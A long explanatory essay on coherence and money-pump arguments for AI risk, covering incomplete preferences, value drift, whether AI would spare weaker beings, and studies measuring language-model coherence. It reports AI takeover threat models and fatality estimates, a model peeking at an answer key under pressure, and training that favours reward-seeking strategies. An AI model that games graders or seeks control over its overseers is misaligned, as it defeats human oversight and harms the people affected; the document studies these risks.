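On trammelling, Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will eat, but the mule doesn't prefer hay to water. It chose a plan arbitrarily and is carrying it out. In the same way, an agent that foresees its possible trades chooses a whole plan at the beginning, and when it later holds firm, it is following that plan.

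The agent has no plan for trades it has never imagined. For some of these cases, Petersen proves that the rule settles no new comparisons if the trades involve only options the agent already faced. If new options keep turning up, some comparisons may become settled, but others stay unsettled however many choices the agent makes.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this "just frontloads all the trammelling" by moving it to the first moment. The objection has some force, because an agent that has picked the plan to sell the forest for $1 million will carry it out as firmly as one that always preferred the money. But the first agent could equally have picked the plan to keep the forest, whereas a coherent agent that preferred the money would always sell. Nobody could have predicted the first agent's choice from its preferences.

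Gustafsson has since also worked on agents with gaps in their preferences. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) discusses when such an agent ought to prefer one gamble to another.

### Can a dealer exploit someone who puts species first?

The owner who would not trade a single pair of bitterns for any amount of money has no gaps or cycles in their preferences, so the money pumps above don't apply. This owner violates only continuity, because no sum would make them accept even a tiny risk to the birds.

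Suppose a stray dog has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one pair, and a dealer offers to tie up the dog for $20. The owner accepts, because to them any reduction in the risk is worth more than any sum of money. They would also pay $20 if the chance were one in a trillion. An owner who gave each pair a large but finite value, such as $20,000, would pay at most two-thousandths of a cent to remove the one-in-a-billion risk.

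Gustafsson regards this as almost a money pump. The dealer collects a fixed sum and gives up almost nothing, since the smaller the risk, the more likely the dog would have stayed away anyway. But the owner gets slightly safer birds, which is what they wanted most, so they don't end up with something worse than they could have had for free. Gustafsson concedes that a rational requirement to avoid such deals may be less plausible than one to avoid paying for what you could keep for free, but he still finds it compelling.

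Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, concludes that the first premise fails here because nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity. He also doubts that an agent that violates continuity would be easy to cheat. An AI system might, for example, regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. If someone promised it an infinite benefit in return for £100, it would still have to consider whether the person was lying and whether the £100 could do more for the same cause elsewhere.

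The owner of the marsh can ask the same questions. If a $20 fence repair would lower the chance of a fox taking a pair from 2% to 1%, paying for the dog first would be a mistake by the owner's own standards. The dealer's offer has to compete with everything else the owner could spend money on that might help the bitterns, such as fences, wardens and water pumps. A dealer who released the dog on purpose could demand more, but that is extortion, which works to some extent on anyone who cares about the birds.

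The absolute priority creates a different problem, because the owner will spend nothing on anything else while money can still make the birds slightly safer. Some risk to the ten pairs of bitterns will always remain, even if a small marsh is enough to house them. An AI system with this ranking might clear a neighbouring wood to build better fences. If it gave the bitterns a large but finite weight instead, they would be almost as safe, and the system would at some point stop building. In this case, becoming more coherent would leave more room for other species.

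A capable system also faces little pressure to give up its absolute priority. Bales points out that mathematicians already have well-developed models of agents that violate continuity, including some that also violate completeness. The system could keep its absolute priority and be orderly in every other respect.

### When would an agent repair itself?

The argument's second premise, that capable agents avoid dominated choices, depends on how real systems develop. Its supporters reason that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and keep the versions that perform best, and that an exploitable system is less competent. Bales rejects this premise too. He adds that an AI system's goals may sometimes matter more than the formal rule that describes its decisions. For example, the four utility functions for dividing land were all coherent but left very different amounts for nature.

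Being vulnerable to a money pump doesn't by itself make an agent more coherent. AI Impacts, on a page written mainly by Grace, describes what must be true before the threat of loss has that effect.

The agent has to detect the flaw. Preferences among three plots of land are easy to check, but an agent that compares 1,000 kinds of land has 499,500 pairwise preferences. A computer could quickly search a written list of them, but the agent may have no such list, only a tendency to choose one way or another when it faces a particular pair.

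The likely loss also has to be large enough for the agent to prioritize fixing the flaw. The agent with circular preferences loses 3 units per cycle only if a dealer offers it the right trades in the right order. If such a dealer turns up once a century, fixing the flaw may use more resources than it saves. Even if dealers are common, the agent could stop the losses without changing its preferences by refusing to trade with anyone who has already sold it the same forest twice.

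The argument also requires that the loss make the agent want to become coherent, and it might not. The agent lost the 3 units through three swaps that it regarded as improvements, so it could conclude either that its preferences are faulty or that being 3 units poorer is fine. Grace is unsure whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, but guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

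Finally, the agent must be able to change its preferences. A person can resolve to stop minding about roads and fail, and an AI system may have no access to the numbers inside it that determine its choices.

AI Impacts concludes that some pressure towards coherence exists, but it may often be too weak to matter. Humans are some evidence of that weakness, since, as Grace notes, people still choose incoherently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer, so AI systems need not change as slowly.

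An AI system's users and developers can also pressure it to become more coherent. Grace imagines an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend, when $5 would have bought all-day access. The assistant may never notice, but the user has a reason to complain and the developer has a reason to fix it.

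But the developer fixes only the incoherence that customers notice. The assistant could learn to compare gym memberships properly and still have no settled ranking of forests and roads. Complete coherence might also sell poorly. Grace argues that if a thorough maximizer does great damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, customers will prefer something less thorough, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. That would limit the market pressure towards coherence, at least where the damage fell on the customer.

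An agent that meets every condition on the list can still make a useless repair to its preferences, as in Grace's example with apples, bananas, oranges and pears. The same could happen to an agent that prefers forest to farm, is indifferent between farm and pasture, prefers pasture to road, and prefers road to forest. Starting with the forest, it pays a dealer 1 unit to swap it for the road, 1 to swap the road for the pasture, nothing to swap the pasture for the farm, and 1 to return to the forest. The agent notices that it prefers pasture to road when it compares them directly, but ranks pasture below road when it compares them through the forest and the farm. It decides to value pasture and road equally. The swap from road to pasture is now free, but the swap from pasture to farm costs 1 unit, so the dealer still collects 3 units a cycle.

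## Would concern for weaker beings survive an agent making its values coherent?

An agent that makes its values coherent could still rank the forest either first or last. The danger to other species therefore depends on which values agents tend to keep when they resolve their inconsistencies.

### Fewer conflicts or fewer values

Grace expects agents made coherent to be less conflicted versions of their former selves. On her page for AI Impacts, she adds that they will usually pursue their goals more forcefully, because internal conflict wastes effort. Two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places won't get far toward either. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort starting and cancelling projects.

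The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a less gentle process in *Value systematization*. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. A milder example is someone who has many separate worries about harm to nature and comes to think of themselves as an environmentalist. The agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values it already has.

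The two accounts give different results for a hypothetical voter who cares about native species, farm animal welfare and cheap food. The voter's district can allow a cage farm for hens that needs little land, a free-range farm that needs much more, or no farm.

| Option | Native species that survive | Yearly saving on food | Hens in cages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage farm | 10 | $300 | Yes |
| Free-range farm | 6 | $200 | No |
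| No farm | 12 | $0 | No |

The voter would give up $250 a year to keep hens out of cages. But the value they place on each species varies between $20 and $60, depending on whether they have just watched a nature film or paid for groceries. The free-range farm is the best option at $20 per species, but having no farm is best at $60.

If Grace is right, the voter will settle on a figure somewhere in that range. If it is below about $33, they choose the free-range farm and six species survive. If it is higher, they choose no farm and all twelve survive. Either way, they reject the cages and still care about species.

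Systematizing could lead the voter to any of the three options. The voter might decide that all their concerns were about suffering. Species would then matter only because of the individual animals in them, and a voter who believed that most wild animals live badly might prefer the free-range farm partly because it leaves fewer of them. If the voter decided instead that their concerns were about human wellbeing, hens and beetles would matter only as far as people enjoyed them, and the voter might choose the cage farm for its extra $100. If the concerns were about respect for nature, cheap food would no longer count, and the voter would choose no farm.

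Ngo also describes how an agent might lose a value altogether. If it merges all but one of its values into a single broad value, the leftover value accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so dropping it makes the set much simpler. A voter who merged concerns about hens and food prices into "wellbeing" might stop valuing the species for this reason.

Coherence doesn't require any of these simplifications. In Ngo's account, the threat to the species comes from a preference for simplicity, which varies by subject even in people. Ngo notes that people often systematize their moral views but rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food. Neural networks have a well-known bias towards simple solutions, and developers may strengthen it because it helps models apply what they have learned to new tasks. But Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people,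 because brains are more limited in size and data than artificial networks and so have more need to simplify.

Simplifying an agent's values can also broaden its concern for others. Ngo mainly worries that an AI system valuing curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. But he also suggests that a system valuing human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might come to value benevolence towards other agents. Both his account and Grace's are conjectures. One commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there are many real examples of people's values becoming simpler, since self-described hardcore utilitarians often seem to have a verbal part of the mind that argues with the rest and sometimes suppresses it.

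### A millionth of humanity's resources

The voter's concern for species was large enough to affect every decision. In 2023 Soares and Christiano debated whether an AI system would have even a tiny concern for weaker beings. Soares had argued in an essay that AI systems would not automatically share many humans' wish for a future that is good for all kinds of beings. Christiano replied in the comments that people care, at least a little, about weak creatures getting what they want, not only about having attractive animals to look at. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this. Biodiversity spending alone is nearly a thousandth of world output, though protecting a species is not the same as giving its members what they want.

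Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI system would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on weaker beings. He found their confidence surprising because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, spend at least a million times that share.

His argument that diverse and incoherent preferences give kindness more chances to appear depends on variety among preferences, not conflict between them, so it does not support step 2. The kind preferences keep roughly their old weight if the agent later reconciles its preferences in the way Grace expects, but they may disappear if it merges them in the way Ngo describes.

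Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly about what to conclude from the circumstances that helped make humans kind. Yudkowsky had named about ten, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano understood him to mean that other minds were unlikely to turn out the same way, because so many accidents were involved. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, because each circumstance seemed to add some kindness separately, and minds that lacked some of them would probably have others.

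Suppose there are ten independent circumstances that can contribute to kindness, each with an even chance of arising. If any one of them is enough to produce some kindness, about 999 in 1,000 kinds of mind would have some, but if all ten are needed, only about one in 1,000 would. The list doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Christiano thought AI systems had comparable influences, since developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for seeming kind. But *Niceness is unnatural*, an earlier essay by Soares, argues that there are many ways to do what kindness did for our ancestors without being kind, and that a system rewarded for seeming kind might learn one of those.

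Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend the $5 helping them develop into creatures that understand friendship. An agent with a small budget for weaker beings might therefore spend none of it on giving them what they want. If it values each dollar spent on contented wild fish at 5 points and each dollar spent on improved fish at 6, it will spend the whole budget on improved fish, however rich it is.

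Christiano replied that most people would try something else if they found that creatures hated their help. *Being nicer than Clippy* describes niceness similarly, as giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. On this view, if aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them.

Soares answered that consent might not be enough. Creatures with inconsistent preferences could agree to every step of a plan and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start, like the victim of a money pump, even if the agent proposing the steps meant well. On this view, incoherence is dangerous mainly in the weaker party. Another commenter pointed out that a kind agent that feared doing such harm could leave the creatures alone. Christiano likewise thought that respect for autonomy would be enough to keep an agent from killing everyone, and that the agent would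 not need to work out what the creatures would want under ideal conditions.

Fish can't agree to a plan or reject one, so people have to guess what they want. It might be pleasure, a habitat like the one they evolved in, or freedom from interference. But as one commenter argued, some course of action is probably better than killing the fish, whichever guess is right. So an agent that is unsure what kindness requires can still be confident that it rules out extermination.

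The exchange changed Soares's view slightly. He thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that a misaligned AI system would reshape existing humans instead of killing them. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares remained much more pessimistic in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI systems' preferences could be slightly human-like in many ways, most of which would not give people even a slightly nice future.

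### Pandas, earwigs and wasps

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the same supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI system that wanted to preserve nature would probably not treat people well, because the human wish to preserve nature is so mixed up with other values. For example, people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many would be glad to see malaria-carrying mosquitoes disappear.

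People might also want to change some of the species they conserve. Screwworm flies and botflies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause extreme pain as they eat their way out. With good enough technology, people could give the larvae an anaesthetic that numbs the host, or make the flies lay their eggs in plants. An AI system that preserved humans in the same way might remove their loneliness or their music.

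This objection is about what an agent preserves, and it applies even to a perfectly coherent agent. Suppose the owner of the marsh values the ten pairs of bitterns at 20 points but counts their swallowing frogs alive as a loss of 5, for a total of 15. A biologist offers to alter the birds so that they eat reeds instead. An owner who wants only that bitterns continue to exist in some form accepts, because the total rises to 20. An owner who also counts the alteration as a loss of 8 refuses, because the total falls to 12. Both owners are coherent, and both value conservation.

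Existing conservation is poor evidence of whether most people would leave a species such as the screwworm as it is if they could easily make a better version. People have left most parasites unchanged, but they have also had little ability to redesign them.

Concern for individual animals can even favour a species' disappearance. One participant in the 2023 exchange would spend much of their money to end factory farming and wished chickens well, but did not value conserving the species and would not mind a future without chickens. An AI system with the same attitude to humans might treat living humans well but see no reason for another generation to exist.

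### Animals that exist and animals that could

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, made a more radical objection. He expected concern for existing weak beings not to survive once an agent reflected on it and gave up its bias towards the status quo. He thought that, after enough reflection, he would probably give no special consideration to beings that happened to be alive in 2022 over others that could exist instead.

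Habryka compared this to people losing their belief in gods and spirits. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that modern people do nothing for the spirits that make crops grow. Modern people do nothing because they no longer think such spirits exist, not because they have become harsher. He suspected that "agent", "preference" and "existing" might turn out to be similarly confused ideas, and that an AI system that understood the world better would replace them.

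Reflection of this kind could be bad for wildlife. Suppose a company offers to replace one wild beetle species with ten new species it has designed. Someone who wants as many species as possible should accept, while someone who wants the existing species to continue should refuse. But on Habryka's view, the second person might later come to see that preference as a mere habit.

An agent can make its values coherent without giving up concern for weaker beings. A person can coherently refuse to exchange blue whales for a grander animal, and also refuse the reverse exchange if the grander animal had come first, though this may look inconsistent. Parents similarly would not exchange their child for a cleverer one, but would feel equally attached to the cleverer one if it were theirs. Their preferences fit a utility function as long as the outcome includes which child they already have. Habryka's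 prediction is therefore about which distinctions agents will still care about after reflection.

Christiano replied that this was really a claim about people, and he didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to think. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found it implausible that most humans would choose on reflection to end human life and use the resources for something else. He thought he would probably want to keep anyone who wanted to live alive. He also expected many people and other agents to make trades or binding commitments before they finished reflecting, so that some of their present values would last even if they later changed their minds.

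Habryka answered that the people in the debate didn't yet know how they would care about others after a lot of reflection. An AI system's concern might look much like a human's at first but later develop into something he would not recognize as concern.

In an essay from a series on otherness and control, Carlsmith points out that if reflection makes values diverge this widely, it should make human values diverge too. Soares has predicted that the first artificial minds will be a mess of interconnected parts whose final goals depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith observes that human minds fit the same description. For example, classical and negative utilitarians agree about most everyday cases and often belong to the same social circles. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about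 preventing suffering, would leave it empty.

Habryka's view could therefore support step 5 without step 2. People's present treatment of whales would be weak evidence of what highly reflective people would do, and so of what a highly reflective AI system would do. But this would be because people have not examined their values, not because their values are inconsistent. Carlsmith does not conclude that everyone's values are disastrous from everyone else's point of view. He thinks that many humans with great power would produce a far better future than an AI system that wanted only paperclips.

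### Agents that steer their own reflection

Agents also have some control over how they change. A commenter objected to Habryka that an agent won't put itself through a process whose result it can predict and finds horrifying. An AI system that started with any kindness would try to stay recognizably kind. Ngo gives a similar reason for doubting that AI systems would come to want something as simple as a particular arrangement of molecules. Their earlier versions would find that goal alien and, if they were anywhere near as conservative as humans, would hesitate to let their values change so much.

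Habryka replied that he didn't expect the process to feel horrifying to those going through it. He is deeply horrified by the reasoning that has led some people to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, but those people endorsed each part of it.

The disagreement depends partly on whether the agent compares each change with its current values or its original ones. Suppose an agent accepts any revision that removes no more than 1% of its current concern for whales, and each revision removes the full 1%. After 100 revisions it has 37% of its original concern, and after 500 it has less than 1%. An agent that compared every revision with its original values could stop this loss much sooner. But it might also reject changes it ought to make, such as caring more about whales after learning that they suffer more than it had thought.

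An agent may have more reason to preserve some of its values than others. In *Robustness of positive values*, TurnTrout recommends giving an AI system a wish to protect and help people rather than only an aversion to killing them, because the wish can lead the system to keep that wish over time. An agent that only refuses to kill whales can delete that rule without breaking it, since the deletion kills no whales. But an agent that wants whales to live can foresee that a later version of itself without that wish would be a threat to them, so it has a reason to keep the wish.

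### Settling for enough

An agent might also leave room for others because it stops once it has enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that such an agent would not reliably keep that limit. If it accepts any plan that is good enough, it will accept building a maximizer, because a maximizer's results are good enough too.

This objection is strong against an agent that always prefers more resources but settles for any plan that brings in at least 50 units. Such an agent has no reason to rule out building a successor that brings in 10,000. If each year it picks at random from ten acceptable plans, one of which is to build a maximizer, it has an 88% chance of building one within twenty years, and the maximizer won't want to change back.

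The objection is weaker against an agent that gains nothing from having more than enough. The agent that wanted its room at 68 degrees needed 50 of the 10,000 units within its reach. It would not build a successor that wanted as much heat as possible, since that would ruin the room. It might build one that kept the room at 68 degrees and used the other 9,950 units for the successor's own project, but only because the agent didn't care what happened to those units. If the agent valued each unit of nature at even 0.001 points, this successor would lower the agent's score by 9.95 points. The agent would then refuse to build it unless a more secure room temperature was worth at least 9.95 points.

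Developers might apply the same idea by satisfying those of an AI system's wants that are easy to satisfy, so that it has less reason to seize what it wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends this mainly for a system that largely wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers. The essay warns that a system far more powerful than humanity would still pose a high risk of taking control. In some circumstances, satisfying the easy wants could also leave a system driven mainly by more ambitious ones, as with the earlier agent that had ninety-nine satiable goals and one open-ended goal.

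## Are AI models becoming more coherent as they become more capable?

If step 3 is right, more capable agents should have preferences that fit together better. Researchers can test this on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies release them in many sizes and anyone can ask one the same question thousands of times. The results are mixed. More capable models usually contradict themselves less when they rank outcomes, but their rankings often don't hold when an outcome changes slightly. On long, difficult tasks, their mistakes are often inconsistent and don't suggest that they are pursuing a single wrong goal.

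These findings come from three different measures. Suppose a charity uses a model to manage a marsh. It could ask the model to choose between described outcomes, such as ten pairs of bitterns or $20,000, and check the answers for cycles, which measures the consistency of its stated preferences. It could offer the model a choice of jobs and record which it takes, which measures the consistency of its actual choices. Or it could tell the model to keep the water at 50 centimetres for a year and check whether it is still doing so at the end, which measures how steadily it pursues one goal. A model might rank bitterns above money in every answer and still let the marsh dry out. The second and third measures matter more for other species because they track what a model does, and its actions are what affect habitat.

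### Choosing between described outcomes

The main evidence for step 3 comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon. The models saw two descriptions at a time and had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders.

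They then picked sets of three outcomes at random and looked for cycles. A model that answered randomly would produce a cycle in a quarter of them. The rate fell sharply as models grew more capable, to below 1% in the largest. Since 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, a rate just under 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles, compared with about five million for random answers.

To find out whether a utility function could describe the answers, the researchers gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

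Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns the difference in scores into a probability using the bell curve. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference as large as the combined spread gives 84%. Scores fitted to some of the answers predicted the others more accurately in larger models. Larger models also valued gambles more nearly at the average value of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

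GPT-4o, one of the models, also gave similar rankings when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or renamed the options. It was more consistent in this respect than the voter whose support for the bitterns depended on how the ballot described them.

But a forced choice can't reveal a gap in preferences. The landowner who could not compare the whole marsh with the half-drained one would still have to answer "A" or "B". When a comparison was close, some models always picked the same letter, whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as indifference, which made their predictions more accurate. The pattern could equally reflect a gap, and the only way to tell is to change the options slightly and ask again.

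One form of incoherence may even increase with capability. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, larger models' answers fitted hyperbolic discounting more closely. They take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting also led the planner described earlier to keep postponing a fishery's recovery. The researchers asked only about choices between now and later, so they didn't observe whether models change their plans as the planner did.

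### Making an outcome slightly better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a stricter test. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, producing 100 "ladders" of seven rungs, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking each question twenty times and reversing the options half the time.

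If a model prefers a 40-hectare nature reserve to a new school, it should also prefer a 50-hectare reserve to that school. A sequence of seven increasing reserve sizes therefore passes only if the model never chooses a larger reserve less often than a smaller one. The table gives the share of sequences that passed for some of the models, with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out its working before it answers.

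| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of three) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not available |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the small and much older Llama model narrowly beat GPT-5.4 even when GPT-5.4 could reason. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model's values more coherent. Reasoning helped all three GPT models, especially the weakest, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

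The models reliably picked the higher rung when shown two from the same ladder. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time. It contradicted itself only when it compared each rung with something else.

A model can do well on the first test and badly on this one. Suppose a model compares a school with reserves of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 hectares. It always prefers a larger reserve to a smaller one. It prefers the school to the reserves of 10, 20 and 50 hectares, and the other four reserves to the school. The sequence fails because the model switches back to the school at 50 hectares. But a utility function that places the school between the 20-hectare and 30-hectare reserves matches 27 of the 28 pairwise choices, or 96%. Only two of the 56 sets of three options contain a cycle. Both include the school and the 50-hectare reserve, with either the 30-hectare or the 40-hectare one.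 Sets drawn at random from 500 unrelated outcomes would rarely contain two options this similar, so they would reveal even fewer cycles.

The strict score also exaggerates how often models go wrong, because a single dip in a sequence's six steps is enough to fail it. If every step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only 61% of sequences would pass, close to the study's average of 59.5%. Ajayi and colleagues found that choices mostly moved in the right direction, and that a rung's position helped predict choices the researchers had set aside.

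In another way, the test is too lenient, because a sequence also passes if nothing changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had some of the highest scores, but on average it chose the bottom rung almost as often as the top one. That can be sensible, since even the best kayak may be worth less than a cure for a disease. But a model that completely ignored the size of a reserve would also pass, and so would the median answer in the survey about oil ponds, which didn't change with the number of birds.

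Failures on the ladders may come from gaps in a model's preferences as well as from firm but contradictory ones. A model that can't compare a reserve with a school has to pick one arbitrarily each time, so its choices can be inconsistent. The models also answered each question separately, without the memory of earlier offers that Thornley's rule requires, so their failures don't show that a dealer could exploit them in a series of trades.

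The two studies also cover different ranges of capability. Mazeika and colleagues included models far weaker than any in the table, such as one with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Coherence might rise quickly among weak models and then level off, in which case both studies could be right about the models they tested.

### Choosing work and doing it

Stated preferences may have little to do with behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting they had rated highest in just over 60% of cases. That is far better than chance, but they still often chose a painting they had rated lower.

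In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose work and then begin it. In one experiment, models picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, they picked one of two professional tasks, from fields such as real estate, manufacturing and health care, and started on it. The researchers cut off the professional work after about a page to save money, but did not warn the models of this before they chose.

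More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. This supports step 3 with choices that had some effect on what the model did next. But several models strongly tended to choose whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and using only the models' rank order it was −0.43, which could be due to chance. For the professional tasks, it was only −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, far too weak to establish a link.

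Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because a preference that depends on the order of the options is incoherent whatever causes it. They are right by the definition of coherence, but the cause still affects what the trend means. If greater capability mainly removes a tendency to pick the first option, it may do little to reconcile a model's preference for saving marshes with its preference for building houses. Mazeika and colleagues treated the same tendency as a way of expressing indifference and averaged it out, so the two studies measure slightly different things.

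The models also preferred to do less of some kinds of work. Each model chose between a task and a version twice as long, then did the one it had chosen. Models were more likely to choose the short version if the task was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, even though Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to produce driven systems. The models may well be tenacious once somebody assigns them a task, but these results show what they preferred when they had a choice. A stable preference for avoiding tedious work is not slack, and making the models more consistent would not remove it.

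Other research also gives reason to doubt that models' preferences closely guide their behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to make models work harder by appealing to the models' preferences and found no reliable effect.

### Keeping to one goal

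In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities are less coherent. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent.

The survey recorded impressions of behaviour, and it's easy to mistake having many values for having inconsistent ones. Sohl-Dickstein's theory is that the more intelligent an entity is, the less well a single goal describes its behaviour. But a single goal also doesn't describe the landowner well, even though the landowner weighed bitterns against money coherently. An ant may look more coherent than a university just because it does fewer things.

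Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and it is large when a model keeps missing in the same direction. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. For squared errors,

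error = bias² + variance.

The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two models each try twice to set the water in a marsh to 50 centimetres.

| | Results | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 34 and 46 cm | 40 cm | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |
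| Large model | 48 and 54 cm | 51 cm | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The large model is much more "incoherent" on this measure, although its results are closer together and closer to the target. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without behaviour becoming more erratic, if bias falls faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, all from 2025, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, but difficulty didn't fully explain the increase. When the researchers divided the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half, errors in the longer half were less consistent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

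Allowing a model to reason more is different from a model happening to reason for longer than usual. This may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the ladder experiment, in which reasoning usually made preferences more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

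The effect of model size varied. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as in the table, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

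The researchers conclude that advanced systems are likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. But their tasks had correct answers, and they believe training had aimed the models at roughly the right ones. They expect bias to dominate if developers train a very capable system towards the wrong target. A system that learned to maximize farmland would then reliably drain the marsh, and its low variance would not protect the bitterns.

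Scattered errors are dangerous too, because a marsh whose water level is right on average may still flood the nests once. Averaging reduces the scatter, and the average of 32 independent answers has a thirty-second of the variance of one. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. This limit applies more to actions than to thinking, since the agent could still make 32 plans and compare them before opening a sluice.

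None of these tasks lasted anywhere near a year, and the evidence on longer sessions is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions at different points in long logs of programming work, and the models' answers hardly changed. But *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models drifted from their usual character during long conversations and tasks. In the paper's own experiment, repeatedly rejecting answers from Google's Gemma 3 made the model more likely to break the rules, and the share of cases in which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The task stayed the same, so the change came from how the session had gone.

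Some developers may train models to be coherent instead of waiting for coherence to emerge. Jhaveri and colleagues describe training methods that reward a model for behaving the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change. Such training could remove the framing effects criticized in money-pump arguments without anyone first losing money because of them. It would also preserve whatever values the model already had, including any that developers dislike.

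### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Most of these experiments compare finished models, so they can't show what makes a model more coherent. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, suggests one mechanism. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

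A crude example shows why. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task with a trick that works only there, or with a general strategy such as working out what the grader wants. The general strategy starts with 1/10,000 the weight of each trick. Each of 1,000 practice rounds multiplies the weight of a successful approach by 1.01.

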